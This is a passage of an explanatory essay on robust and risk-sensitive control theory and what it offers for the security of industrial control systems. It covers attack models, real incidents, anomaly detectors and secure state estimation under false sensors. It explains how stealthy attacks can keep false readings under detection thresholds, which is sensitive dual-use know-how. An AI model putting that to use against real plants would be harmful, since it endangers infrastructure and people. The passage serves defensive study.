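For small θ this is close to the ordinary average. As θ grows, the exponential gives more weight to the rare voyages on which C is large. The best gain is k = 1/√(1 − θ), which also solves the game with θ = 1/γ². A designer with θ = 0.64 picks k = 5/3. At θ = 1 the criterion can't distinguish between gains, because over a long enough voyage the expectation is infinite for every k, just as the game has no solution at γ = 1.

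The agreement follows from an identity in probability theory:

(2/θ) log E[exp(θC/2)] = max over Q of {E_Q[C] − (2/θ)D(Q)}

Q ranges over alternative probability distributions for the noise, and D(Q) is the relative entropy, which measures how far Q departs from the original distribution. When Q is white noise plus a push w, D(Q) is half the expected energy of w. The penalty in the formula is then 1/θ, or γ², per unit of energy, the same as the opponent's penalty in the game. Penalizing bad outcomes exponentially is therefore the same calculation as playing against an opponent whose energy use is penalized.

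Whittle solved the risk-sensitive linear problem in 1981, and Glover and Doyle connected it with H-infinity bounds in 1988. According to Baras, of the University of Maryland, the equivalence between robust control, a game and risk-sensitive control also holds for nonlinear systems with incomplete measurements. But the equivalence depends on a quadratic penalty on the disturbance w. That penalty comes from the Gaussian distribution, and a real attacker has no reason to limit w in this way.

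### What feedback cannot remove

Feedback that suppresses disturbances at some frequencies usually amplifies them at others. Engineers measure this with the sensitivity S = 1/(1 + L), where L is the same loop response that determines the stability margins. The magnitude |S(jω)| is the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance at frequency ω. A high peak in |S| also means a small stability margin.

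Hendrik Bode found in the 1940s, while working on amplifiers, that the designer cannot shape this curve freely. In the form that Chen, in *principles of feedback design*, gives for stable systems,

∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)|dω = −(π/2) × lim sL(s) as s → ∞

If L falls off at least as fast as 1/s² at high frequencies, the limit and the integral are both zero. So if ln|S| is negative in one frequency band, it must be positive in another. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing a waterbed down in one place raises it elsewhere.

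So far, the ship's loop has been L = k/s, for which the integral is −πk/2 and |S| is below 1 at every frequency. This depends on a rudder that acts instantly. If the commanded speed instead builds up with a lag of half a time unit, then L = k/(s(0.5s + 1)) and the integral is zero. Raising k from 1 to 5/3 then lowers the sensitivity to a slow disturbance, at ω = 0.1, from 0.10 to 0.06, but raises the peak of |S| from 1.27 to 1.41.

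The lag also reverses the ranking of the two controllers. With the lag, the worst-case gain is 1.46 for k = 1 and 1.52 for k = 5/3, so the controller that won the game is now worse on the measure it was designed for. This does not contradict the small-gain theorem, whose guarantee for k = 5/3 covers only errors of size up to 0.86. The lag removes almost all the effect of very fast commands, which is an error of size about 1.

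Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, relate the integral to how much faster the system becomes when the loop is closed. For the ship without lag, feedback moves the single pole from 0 to −k, and the integral grows in proportion to k. With the lag, feedback moves two poles, but their sum stays at −2 and the integral is zero.

The constraint is stricter for unstable plants. If the loop gain falls fast enough at high frequency, the integral of ln|S| over positive frequencies equals π times the sum of the growth rates of the unstable motions, so amplification must exceed suppression. Real hardware can act only up to some frequency, so the excess has to fit below it. If deviations grow like e^t and feedback has no effect above 10 radians per time unit, the peak of |S| is at least e^(π/10), or about 1.37, even if the controller suppresses nothing. Stein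 (2003) stressed that most of the dangerous applications of automatic control involve such plants, with deviations that grow too fast for a human operator to handle.

### The price of robustness

The robust controller's extra noise cost depends on the plant as well as on the size of the uncertainty set. Suppose the ship has a weaker rudder, with strength b, so that dx/dt = bu + w. The same algebra gives k = 1/√(1 − 1/(bγ)²), and the noise cost becomes (1 + k²)/(2bk). With γ = 2.5, the robust controller's noise cost is 0.4 percent higher than the noise-optimal controller's at full strength (b = 1) and 13 percent higher at half strength (b = 0.5).

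Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, worked out the general form of this dependence. Their plant receives both random noise and an adversarial input. The adversary's average power is limited, and at each step it knows the state and the noise so far, but not future noise. When the controller measures the whole state, the best controller is an H-infinity controller of the kind the game produces. Its γ depends on the adversary's power limit and on the noise statistics, which are not needed to design the ordinary LQG controller.

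They then bounded the extra cost that this controller incurs when there is no adversary. The upper bound is proportional to σ²/(γ⁴ν), where σ² is the variance of the noise and ν measures controllability, meaning how well commands can move the state in the direction that is hardest to reach. The lower bound is proportional to σ²η²/γ⁴, where η measures how strongly disturbances can move the plant when the noise-optimal controller is running. On the ship, doubling γ from 2 to 4 reduces the excess noise cost from 0.0104 to 0.0005, a factor of 20. For larger γ the factor settles at 16, which matches the fourth power in the bounds. Mild robustness therefore adds little cost on a plant that responds well to commands, but can add a lot on one that responds weakly in some direction.

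The corresponding result for estimation involves observability, how clearly the measurements reveal each part of the state. When Lee and colleagues weakened the sensor of a one-state system, the robust filter's excess error grew. Their lower bound on this error tracked the true value closely, but their upper bound was too high by several orders of magnitude. The bounds are therefore better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size on a particular machine. In a two-state example, poor controllability and poor observability compounded each other.

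Another of their experiments balances a pole on a cart using a camera that sees only one point on the pole. The lower the point, the less the camera reveals about the pole's angle. They designed the controllers using a linear, discrete-time approximation and tested them in a simulation of the full nonlinear system, with small random noise and no adversary. At all three heights they tried, the robust controller had a clearly lower cost than LQG, and the margin grew as the point moved down. The robust controller did about as well as a mixed H2/H-infinity design.

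That result seems to conflict with *Robust and Gain-Scheduling H2 Control Techniques for LFT Uncertain and Parameter-Dependent Systems* (2026), which argues that H-infinity design is often needlessly conservative when disturbances are random. The usual comparison assumes that the model is exact, in which case LQG has the lower cost by definition. On the cart, the model was slightly wrong, and the controller that allowed for error had the lower cost even without an attack. The criticism is fair when the model is good and the designer has allowed for much larger errors than actually occur.

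The opponent is weaker in distributionally robust control, where it chooses only the distribution of the noise. Martin and Belgioioso (2026), in *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control*, consider a designer who has only a finite sample of past noise and guards against every distribution within a distance ρ of that sample. Distance here measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the true distribution lies within ρ of the sample, the excess cost over a controller designed for the true distribution grows at most in proportion to ρ when ρ is small, and at most in proportion to ρ² when ρ is larger.

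In the simulations with 50 or 100 samples, a little robustness lowered the true cost, because a controller fitted to so few samples overfits to chance features of the data. With larger samples, any robustness raised the true cost. The theory requires a prohibitive number of samples, which grows like 1/ρ^d, where d is the number of random quantities. The five-step example has 14 such quantities, so halving the radius ρ takes about 16,000 times as much data. However, the cost bound often held in the simulations with far fewer samples, so the requirement is probably much too strict.

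How much such an opponent changes the design depends on what the controller can measure and on whether successive disturbances may be related. *Distributionally Robust LQG with Kullback-Leibler Ambiguity Sets* (2025) studies incomplete measurements, with relative entropy as the distance, and finds that the best controller is still linear. Sharifi Kolarijani and colleagues show that if the controller measures the whole state, and the noise has zero mean and is independent from step to step, the noise-optimal gain is already optimal for every distribution in the set, and only the cost that the designer can guarantee changes. In the ship example, stronger noise multiplies the cost of every k by the same factor, so k = 1 remains the best. The opponent in the H-infinity game forces a different k because its pushes need not be independent. It can keep pushing the same way, or push harder the further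 the ship has drifted.

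## Why robustness transfers to cybersecurity, and where the transfer stops

The opponent in the H-infinity game is imaginary, but real attackers can also disturb a plant. Most controllers are now small computers on a network, and an intruder can change the commands, the readings or the controller's own program. Cárdenas, Amin and Sastry (2008), in *Research Challenges for the Security of Control Systems*, proposed analysing such attacks with the equations that control engineers already used for noise. At the time, most work on protecting control systems dealt with random faults. Computer security dealt with deliberate attacks, but concentrated on protecting information and rarely addressed what an attack does to a pump or a turbine.

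### Attacks as extra terms in the loop

Their model adds one term to each equation of the loop:

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + w(k) + Γa(k)

y(k) = Cx(k) + v(k) + Ψs(k)

The attacker chooses a(k) and s(k), which are zero until the attack begins, and the matrices Γ and Ψ determine where they enter. (Cárdenas and colleagues use other letters and leave out the measurement noise v.) The new terms appear alongside w and v, so the plant responds to a deliberate push as it would to an accidental one of the same size and timing.

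Two kinds of attack fit this form. In a denial-of-service attack, the attacker stops data from arriving, for example by jamming a radio link or flooding the network. In a deception attack, the attacker sends false data, such as a wrong value, a wrong time or a wrong sender. With Γ = B and Ψ equal to the identity matrix, the terms are:

| Attack | Added term | What arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service on the actuators | a = −u | No command |
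| Deception on the actuators | a = −u + α | The attacker's command, α |
| Denial of service on the sensors | s = −(Cx + v) | A reading of zero |
| Deception on the sensors | s = −(Cx + v) + β | The attacker's reading, β |

Suppose a current pushes the ship in the thought experiment sideways by 1 metre per step. The autopilot removes half the offset each step, so the ship settles 2 metres from its line. If someone then jams the rudder commands, the ship drifts another metre per step and is 100 metres off its line after 98 steps.

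If the attacker jams the readings instead, the result depends on how the autopilot handles missing data. If it treats a missing reading as zero, it steers as though the ship were on its line, and the ship drifts as before. If it reuses the last reading, 2 metres, it keeps commanding 1 metre of correction per step, which happens to cancel the current. The zero in the table is a convention, and a model of a real controller should handle missing data the way that controller does.

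Permanently losing the rudder is the same as multiplying its strength by m = 0. In the continuous version of the ship, this is a model error of size 1, and the largest error the small-gain theorem allows stays below 1 however large k is. So no autopilot setting is guaranteed to withstand the loss of the ship's only rudder.

### The argument for transfer

With K for the controller, D for the uncertainty set and J₀ for the required performance, the argument runs:

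1. J(K, d) ≥ J₀ for every departure d in D.
2. The attacker's tampering, combined with whatever noise and model error are present at the same time, is a member of D.
3. Therefore performance stays at or above J₀ during the attack.

The conclusion holds whatever the attacker knows or wants. Take the ship in calm water again, and let D contain every sequence of position errors in which no single error exceeds 10 metres. The ship's offset from its line at the next step is at most half its current offset plus half the error, so a ship that starts within 10 metres of its line stays within 10 metres. Even an attacker who has read the autopilot's source code and reacts to every movement of the ship cannot push it past that limit with errors from D. The engineer also does not need to estimate how likely an attack is. LQG's guarantee about average cost does not transfer in this way, because it depends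 on the noise statistics.

The second premise refers to the combined error because tampering can add to natural noise. If noise alone can reach 10 metres, an attacker who adds another 10 can produce an error of 20, which is outside D.

An engineer can prove the first premise from a model of the plant. The second is a claim about what an attacker is able and willing to do, and the additive equations don't support it, because α and β in the table can be any numbers. This lets the equations describe almost any attack on the signals, but a guarantee requires a limit on α and β.

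### Errors larger than the set

Ships are the simplest case of an attacker exceeding the limit. Counterfeit satellite signals can shift a ship's apparent position by kilometres, and a guarantee for errors of up to 10 metres does not cover errors that large. The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near Jeddah in May 2025 after such signals had falsified its position, and in 2026 false signals misled ships in the Gulf.

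Enlarging D would not have produced a better autopilot. Suppose D contains every constant error of up to a kilometre in either direction. One ship is a kilometre to the right of its line and another is a kilometre to the left, but each receiver's error places its ship on the line. Both autopilots read zero deviation, so any control rule that uses only this receiver must give both ships the same commands. The ships therefore stay two kilometres apart, and at least one of them is always a kilometre or more off its line.

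The simple autopilot settles no more than a kilometre off under these errors, so no autopilot using the same signal can have a smaller worst-case error. To reduce that error, the ship needs a second source of information that the false signal does not affect, such as radar or water depth.

### Choosing the target and the moment

An attacker can also do great harm with tampering that looks small compared with ordinary faults. Teixeira (2014), in *Toward Cyber-Secure and Resilient Networked Control Systems*, gives two differences between faults and attacks. Engineers assume that simultaneous faults do not act together, but an attacker can coordinate attacks at many points. An attacker also has an objective, unlike a fault.

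A small example that Teixeira uses to explain fault tolerance also shows what an objective is worth. The plant has three actuators and would diverge without them:

dx/dt = x + u₁ + u₂ + u₃

The controller sets u₁ = −0.1x, u₂ = −0.4x and u₃ = −x, which gives dx/dt = −0.5x, so deviations die out. The system remains stable if the first actuator fails (dx/dt = −0.4x) or the second fails (dx/dt = −0.1x). If the third fails, dx/dt = 0.5x, and any deviation doubles every 1.4 time units. When each actuator is equally likely to fail, a single failure makes the system unstable one time in three, but an attacker who knows the three gains and can jam one channel will jam the third.

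Teixeira's remedy is to detect the failure and adjust the remaining actuators' gains so that they again add up to −1.5. This helps just as much when jamming causes the failure, as long as the attacker leaves at least one actuator working and the controller detects the failure in time.

The timing of an attack can matter as much as the choice of channel. In the earlier example of the ship in calm water, the receiver has a random error of 6 metres. If the autopilot reuses the last reading when new ones stop arriving, an outage after a 14-metre reading makes it command a 7-metre correction at every step, and 15 steps take the ship just over 100 metres off its line. About one reading in twenty is as large as 14 metres. If an engineer tests the autopilot with 15-step outages that start at random, the ship stays within 100 metres of its line about 95 percent of the time. An attacker who can see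 the readings can wait for a large one before jamming the link, and the ship then goes beyond 100 metres almost every time.

The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, combined several attack channels. *A systems and control perspective of CPS security* (Dibaji, Pirani and colleagues, 2019), a paper on cyber-physical systems (CPS), reports that the attackers recorded readings from an Iranian uranium enrichment plant during normal operation. They then replayed these readings to the monitoring stations while sending commands that damaged the centrifuges. An accidental centrifuge fault would not also have made the operators' displays look normal.

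A related program, fast16, dates from about 2005, and the security company SentinelOne published the first analysis of it in April 2026. Symantec's *Fast16*, a later analysis, concludes that the program tampered with simulations of high-explosive detonations, almost certainly to sabotage nuclear weapons research. The program let each simulation run correctly until the critical stage approached, and only then altered the results. The experts quoted in Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* believe the target was Iran.

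Here the feedback loop ran through engineers rather than an automatic controller. They read a result, changed the design and ran the simulation again. An engineer who doubts a result can repeat the run on another computer, which is an excellent check against faulty machines. If each machine independently gives a wrong answer once in a thousand runs, both will be wrong about once in a million. But fast16 spread through the local network, so the second computer gave the same false answer as the first. SentinelOne's researchers described the aim as "equivalent inaccurate calculations across an entire facility" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026).

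It is unclear how well this fooled anyone. David Albright, a physicist who studies nuclear programmes, told Zero Day that engineers would probably not have found reductions of 1 to 5 percent unusual. But Symantec says an expert might have spotted inconsistencies, because fast16 changed single values without changing related ones. The attackers also seem to have added support for an older version of the simulation software after adding it for a newer one, perhaps because the engineers had gone back to the old version when their results looked wrong.

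### When the controller is no longer in charge

The inequality J(K, d) ≥ J₀ holds for a particular controller K. If an attacker replaces K with another controller, the inequality is still true of K but no longer applies to the plant. We can write the replacement as a deception attack on the actuators, with a = −u + α, but then only the physical limits of the machinery constrain α.

In 2000, operators at the sewage works of Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia, at first mistook an attack for a leak. Cárdenas and colleagues recount that, soon after a contractor had installed a new control system, pumps stopped running when needed, alarms failed to report and the control centre lost contact with pumping stations. A million litres of sewage flooded the grounds of a hotel, a park and a river. The operators did not suspect an attack even when they noticed valves opening without a command. After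 months of logging, they found that counterfeit controllers were operating the valves. A former employee of the contractor had made 46 reported attacks over about four months, hoping that the utility would hire him to solve the problem. Dibaji and colleagues instead give the duration as three months and the motive as revenge.

Better stability margins in the legitimate controller would not have affected those valves. The discovery was also delayed because the operators had experience with faults and so had an innocent explanation for each new failure.

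In July 2026, attackers interfered with controllers at many American water utilities. CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, reported a significant increase in such activity and said that over 100 water systems were targeted that month (TechRadar, 2026). The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reports that the intruders changed the controllers' network addresses and passwords. Operators could no longer monitor the equipment, which in some cases stopped working. At least one organisation found altered control programs at several sites.

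In Braham, Minnesota, a city of about 1,700 people and one of the places affected, the pump at the treatment plant stopped. NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* reports that residents drew on a backup tank and workers restored the flow within a couple of hours by operating the pump by hand. Some other utilities fared worse. Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026) mentions flooding and pressure losses, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. The FBI's notice does not name the attackers, but two groups linked to Iran later claimed responsibility for the Minnesota attack.

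That attack hit more than 30 municipal systems in two days. A reliability engineer would normally treat pump failures in different towns as nearly independent, and might count on one town to lend staff or equipment to another. The FBI points out that third parties had set up similar networks for several of the victims, so a method that worked on one could work on the next. Intruders can also attack the safeguards. In the wider campaign covered by the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), attackers falsified operators' displays and disabled shutdown and alarm functions, according to Mondaq's summary.

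An intruder may leave the controller in place and change its target. In October 2026, hackers raised the target temperature of refrigerators in hundreds of French supermarkets to 50 °C. ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack* describes spoiled food, fires, and floods from sprinkler systems. The manager of one shop thought the attack had begun about 11 pm, five hours before a delivery driver found the stock room flooded. According to The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026), shops in at least half a dozen European countries reported similar attacks in early November.

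A controller that corrects the difference between the measured temperature x and a target x* uses a rule such as u = −k(x − x*). Raising x* by 45 degrees has the same effect as making the thermometer read 45 degrees too low, just as a false position fix moves the ship onto the wrong line. Robustness can then help the attacker, because the loop treats any cooling of the cabinet as a disturbance and counteracts it. Some reports say the hackers also forced the equipment into a constant defrost cycle, in which case they overrode more than the target temperature.

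None of the attacks on water utilities or refrigerators required any control theory. The hackers found old equipment connected directly to the internet, often with weak or default passwords, and the official advice was to disconnect it and change the passwords. But publicly known incidents are a biased sample of all tampering, because they leave out attacks that nobody recognized. If a robust controller absorbs a small attack, the operators will probably mistake it for noise, and they may mistake a successful attack for a fault.

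### Checksums and cryptographic hashes

In a 2014 talk, *From CRCs to resilient control systems*, Cárdenas compared robust control, fault-tolerant control and safety shutdowns to error-correcting codes. He argued that, like the codes, they protect against the vast majority of random faults but are not secure against attacks in the way that cryptographic hash functions are.

The CRC in the title stands for cyclic redundancy check, a common checksum for detecting errors. The sender uses a public rule to calculate a number from the message and attaches it, and the receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results. A 32-bit checksum has 2³² possible values, so a randomly garbled message has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of matching its checksum. If a link garbled one message every second, a bad one would get through about once every 136 years.

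Someone who alters the message on purpose can calculate the checksum of the altered version and attach that, and the receiver will always accept it. If the attacker can't change the checksum, perhaps because the receiver already has it, they can try small variations of the false message until one matches. This takes about 4.3 billion attempts, which an ordinary computer can make in minutes, and some algebra makes the search unnecessary. The one-in-4.3-billion chance that an accidental error goes unnoticed therefore offers little protection against deliberate tampering.

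A cryptographic hash function makes the search impractical. With a 256-bit hash, finding a second message that matches would take around 10⁷⁷ attempts. An attacker can still replace both the message and its hash, because the hash function is also public. To prevent that, the sender and receiver include a secret key in the calculation. Even then, as Cárdenas and colleagues note, an attacker who obtains the key or takes over the sensor can send false readings that pass the check.

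Comparing an H-infinity bound with the checksum's one-in-4.3-billion figure is a little unfair to robust control, because the bound is not a probability. Its counterpart is a less famous property of the same checksum, which detects every error confined to a run of 32 bits or fewer. An attacker who could alter only such a run would fail every time, by the same reasoning that protects the ship from errors of up to 10 metres. But in both cases, nothing limits the attacker to the errors that the guarantee covers.

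### A layer of defence, and how to test it

Teixeira argues that methods designed to detect faults and reduce their effects can do the same for attacks, because attacks affect a plant's physical behaviour much as faults do. These methods add a layer of defence behind encryption and access control. Dibaji and colleagues divide defences into prevention, resilience, and detection and isolation. A robust controller provides resilience because it may limit the damage from an intruder who can make only small or brief changes, though it does nothing to keep intruders out.

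In the 2014 talk, Cárdenas objected mainly to how engineers judge such a layer. He knew of no systematic study of how much the existing protections help against attacks, and he warned against evaluating security mechanisms with the tools of reliability. In the example of the ship with the jammed receiver, the autopilot passes 95 percent of reliability tests with random outages. Its pass rate falls to near zero in a security test with outages of the same length, where the tester sees the readings and chooses when the outage happens.

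Both views seem right. Robust control is useful against tampering that stays within the set of errors it was designed for, but an engineer who calls it a security measure has to explain why an attacker can't go outside that set. A limit on the size of errors is hard to defend, because an attacker can usually send a large false number as easily as a small one.

Cárdenas and colleagues had suggested a different kind of limit in 2008. Their adversary can block p channels for q steps. They call a plant secure if, for every such adversary, some sequence of commands keeps the state within a safe range with a probability of at least 1 − ε at each step. This is still a worst case over a set, but the set is now defined by the attacker's resources instead of the size of the error. For the ship with a 1-metre current and a 100-metre corridor, if the autopilot has settled 2 metres off its line when it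 loses the rudder channel, the ship stays in the corridor for 98 steps. If the autopilot had held the ship 50 metres upstream, it would stay in for 150 steps, but the autopilot would be less accurate in normal operation.

An engineer can find evidence about p by checking whether the channels have separate keys, cables and suppliers. If one contractor installed every controller with the same password, an attacker who can get into one can get into them all, so p is the number of controllers in the plant.

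## Estimating the true state when some sensors are false

If an attacker controls only some of the sensors, software can compare the readings with one another and with a model of the plant. It may then recognise the false readings, or work out the true state despite them.

### The residual detector

The simplest detector uses the residual that a Kalman filter already computes. For each new set of readings it goes through four steps:

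1. Predict the readings from the latest estimate and the last command: ŷ(k) = Cx̂(k).
2. Compare them with the actual readings: r(k) = y(k) − ŷ(k).
3. Divide each sensor's residual by its normal standard deviation, square the results and add them up: g(k) = r₁²/σ₁² + r₂²/σ₂² + …
4. Raise an alarm if g(k) exceeds a threshold τ.

If the residuals of different sensors are correlated, step 3 uses their covariance matrix. When the noise is Gaussian and the model is correct, g has a chi-squared distribution, so the designer can look up the τ that gives a tolerable rate of false alarms.

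The threshold τ must be above zero because noise makes the residual nonzero even when nobody interferes, and an alarm with no margin would sound at every reading. Suppose waves push the ship of the thought experiment sideways at random, with a standard deviation of 3.5 metres per step, and the receiver has its usual noise of 6 metres. The Kalman filter for this ship adds 7/16 of each residual to its estimate, and without interference the residual has a standard deviation of 8 metres. If τ = 9, the alarm sounds when the residual exceeds 24 metres. With one reading a minute, this produces a false alarm about every six hours.

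An attacker who knows the filter can replace each fix with one just under 24 metres to the right of the prediction without setting off the alarm. Each false fix moves the estimate 10.5 metres to the right, and the autopilot steers left to compensate. After 100 minutes the ship is about a kilometre off its line, but its estimated position is never more than 21 metres off. Tampering that keeps the residual within the range of ordinary noise is called a stealthy attack.

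| Alarm when the residual exceeds | Average time between false alarms | Hidden drift per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 16 m | 22 minutes | 420 m |
| 24 m | 6 hours | 630 m |
| 32 m | 11 days | 840 m |
| 40 m | 3.3 years | 1,050 m |

A hundred residuals of nearly 24 metres, all in the same direction, would be an extraordinary coincidence, but a test that treats each reading separately ignores it. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total:

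S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + |r(k)| − b)

The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds its threshold. The residual averages 6.4 metres in size in normal operation here, and the designer sets b a little above that so that S keeps falling back towards zero. With b = 8, the attacker can let S climb to the threshold once, but must then hold the residual at 8 metres. That cuts the drift to 210 metres an hour, half the lowest figure in the table.

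Even this drift can grow without limit, because the ship does not naturally return to its line and the hidden errors add up. In a linear plant whose deviations die out by themselves, the hidden error stays bounded as long as the residual does.

### Judging a threshold by the damage it allows

Engineers usually score a detector by the share of attacks it catches at a given rate of false alarms. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues point out that an attacker who adapts to the detector's threshold reduces that share to zero, whatever the threshold is. They propose instead plotting the most damage an undetected attacker can do per unit of time against the average time between false alarms.

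In an earlier study, *Attacks Against Process Control Systems*, Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues also judged thresholds by damage. They simulated a simplified version of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test case in which two gases react to form a liquid. The reactor normally runs at 2,700 kilopascals (kPa), and above 3,000 kPa the equipment may be damaged or explode. The simulated attacks targeted three sensors, which measure the pressure, the production rate and the share of one reactant in the waste gas.

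Without a detector, only the pressure sensor was critical. When it reported the lowest possible value, the controller closed a valve to raise the pressure, and the true pressure passed 3,000 kPa within 20 hours. False values from either of the other sensors never had this effect. When readings were blocked for 20 hours, the pressure stayed below 2,900 kPa in all 20 runs.

Cárdenas and colleagues then gave each sensor a CUSUM test based on a linear model of the plant. They set the test's parameter b from 10,000 runs without attacks. Because the reactor takes at least ten hours to become dangerous, they could accept slow alarms, so they chose high thresholds, which produced no false alarms in 1,000 further runs. When an attacker halved the pressure reading, the test raised an alarm after about 40 minutes, and the controller replaced the reading with the model's prediction. Without the detector,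 the same attack made the reactor unsafe after about 13 hours.

The harder test was an attacker who knew the model, the thresholds and the controller's commands, and who wanted to stay hidden for 20 hours. The simulated attacker tried three strategies:

- A surge attack falsifies the reading as much as possible at once, then holds S at the threshold. The reactor responded so slowly that the attacker had used up the allowance before the pressure rose much.
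- A bias attack shifts the reading by a constant amount. To stay hidden for n steps, the shift from the predicted value can be at most τ/n + b. For a very patient attacker this approaches b, which was 4.1 kPa for the pressure sensor, compared with a safety margin of 300 kPa.
- A geometric attack starts with tiny errors and saves the largest for the end. This was the most effective.

The detector missed these attacks, but none of them raised the pressure above 3,000 kPa. Cárdenas and Daescu later reported in *Evaluating the Security of Anomaly Detection in CPS* that the reactor stayed safe for any threshold "below 1.8", which apparently means 1.8 times the chosen values.

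This reactor is slow and well designed, and Cárdenas and colleagues warn that many large control systems are less resilient. Urbina and colleagues got less reassuring results on a room-sized water treatment plant, where an attacker who falsified the acidity sensor could always, given enough time, push the water below pH 5, which damages the filter membranes. This took more than five minutes with the best model they tried and less than three with a simpler linear model. In another part of the plant, the attacker tried to make a tank overflow. A test on single readings prevented this only at thresholds that caused many false alarms, while CUSUM prevented it with a false alarm about every 170 minutes.

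### Outvoting the false sensors

Redundant sensors may reveal the true state, which an alarm does not. Suppose the water under the ship is 20 metres deep and five sensors measure it, each normally wrong by at most 1 metre. The three untampered sensors read 19.4, 20.1 and 20.7, and an attacker makes the other two read 500. The mean is 212 metres, and the attacker can raise it without limit by sending larger numbers. The median, which is the middle reading in order of size, is 20.7 metres.

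With two false sensors out of five, the median is always within 1 metre of the true depth. Three of the readings are at or below the median, and at most two of them are false, so at least one sound reading is at or below it. By the same argument, at least one sound reading is at or above it. The median therefore lies between two sound readings, both of which are within 1 metre of the true depth.

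If three of the five sensors are false, neither the median nor any other rule can guarantee the right depth. Suppose the readings are 20, 20, 500, 500 and 500. Either the depth is 20 and three sensors are false, or it is 500 and two are false. The readings are identical in both cases, so any rule that is right in one case is wrong in the other. Software can still detect that the readings disagree, even with four false sensors, as long as the fifth reading differs from the others. Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015), in *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*, connect this difference between detecting false readings and correcting them to error-correcting codes, where detecting an altered message takes less redundancy than repairing it.

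Most plants do not have five copies of the same sensor, so estimating their state depends on observability. A system is observable if the readings over a period of time determine its whole state. If the ship's state consists of its position and speed, a satellite receiver makes the ship observable, because two successive positions determine the speed. A speed log alone does not, because the same speed readings could come from any starting position.

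*Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2014) gives the general condition. Without noise, software can recover the state despite any q false sensors if and only if the system stays observable no matter which 2q sensors are removed.

The factor of 2 arises for the same reason as the tie between 20 and 500. Suppose removing a particular set of 2q sensors makes the system unobservable. Then two different voyages can produce identical readings on the remaining sensors. During one voyage, an attacker who controls q of the 2q sensors can make them report what they would have read on the other. Then q sensors match one voyage, q match the other, and the rest match both.

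A ship with three satellite receivers and two speed logs can therefore tolerate one false sensor, because removing any two sensors leaves at least one receiver. It can't tolerate two, because removing four might leave only a speed log. With two receivers and three logs, it can't tolerate even one false sensor. If the receivers disagree by a constant kilometre, the logs can't show which one is right.

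In this condition, q is the number of false sensors, regardless of how the attacker made them false. One counterfeit satellite signal can falsify the readings of all three receivers at once, which makes q = 3.

### Searching for the false sensors

Even when the condition guarantees that an answer exists, finding it can take a lot of computation. The obvious method is to guess which sensors are false, fit a state to the recent readings of the others, and check whether the discrepancies are small enough to be noise. The controller needs a new answer at every step, and there are 10 ways to choose two false sensors out of five, 15,504 ways to choose five out of 20, and about 10 billion ways to choose ten out of 50.

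*Secure Estimation and Control for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Adversarial Attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2014) borrows a shortcut from compressed sensing, a set of techniques for recovering signals that are mostly zeros. If most sensors are sound, the errors an attacker adds are mostly zeros too. The shortcut is to find the state with the smallest total discrepancy from the readings, rather than the state that contradicts the fewest sensors, which requires the search. This is a convex problem, which a computer can solve quickly. For the five depth sensors, the depth x that minimises the sum of |yᵢ − x| is the median, whereas minimising the sum of squares would give the mean.

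Fawzi and colleagues also showed that the designer can treat estimation and control separately, because a resilient estimator is enough to build a controller that keeps the plant stable under sensor attacks.

Shoukry and colleagues object that the shortcut can give the wrong answer even when the condition for recovery holds. For example, suppose four depth sensors read 20 metres, and a fifth, false sensor, which reports in decimetres, reads 5,000. For a depth of 20 metres, the total discrepancy is 5,000 − 200 = 4,800. For a depth of 500 metres, it is only 4 × 480 = 1,920. The shortcut therefore picks 500 metres, although four of the five sensors agree on 20. Converting the units fixes this case, but when sensors measure different quantities, there may be no obvious scale that gives them equal weight.

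Their own method still searches for the false sensors, but it can rule out many combinations at once. Each sensor gets a yes-or-no variable for "false", and a logical formula requires that at most q sensors are marked false and that every other sensor fits the state to within its noise bound. A satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values that make such a formula true, proposes which sensors are false, and a second program checks whether any state fits the rest. If the readings of two depth sensors differ by more than 2 metres, at least one sensor must be false, so the solver can discard every combination that marks neither as false without trying each one. In simulations this method was about ten times faster than the alternatives, and its answer is correct to within a stated tolerance.

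That method assumes the noise has a known bound. Gaussian noise has no bound, so a disagreement of any size between two sensors could be due to chance. Mishra and colleagues illustrate their solution with three sensors, one of which may be false. For each pair, the software runs a Kalman filter and checks over a long period whether the readings match the filter's estimates as closely as expected given the noise. It then uses a pair that passes. That pair may include the false sensor, but only if the attack does not noticeably increase the average error.

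No method can guarantee more than this, because an attacker can always make a sensor report zero, leaving the software with only the others. If the ship in waves had three receivers with independent errors, its filter could predict its position with a standard deviation of 4.4 metres. With two receivers the standard deviation is 4.7 metres, so tolerating one false receiver adds about 30 centimetres. The guarantee assumes that the attacker never switches to a different sensor. It also applies to averages over a long time window, during which the ship may have to act on a bad estimate.

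Set-based methods return a set of possible states instead of a single estimate. *Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors* (Niazi, Chong and colleagues, 2023) shows how to compute a set that is certain to contain the true state, even if only one sensor is unattacked. The noise must have known bounds, and the system must be observable from every group of sensors of a chosen size, which can be at most the number of sensors certain to be unattacked.

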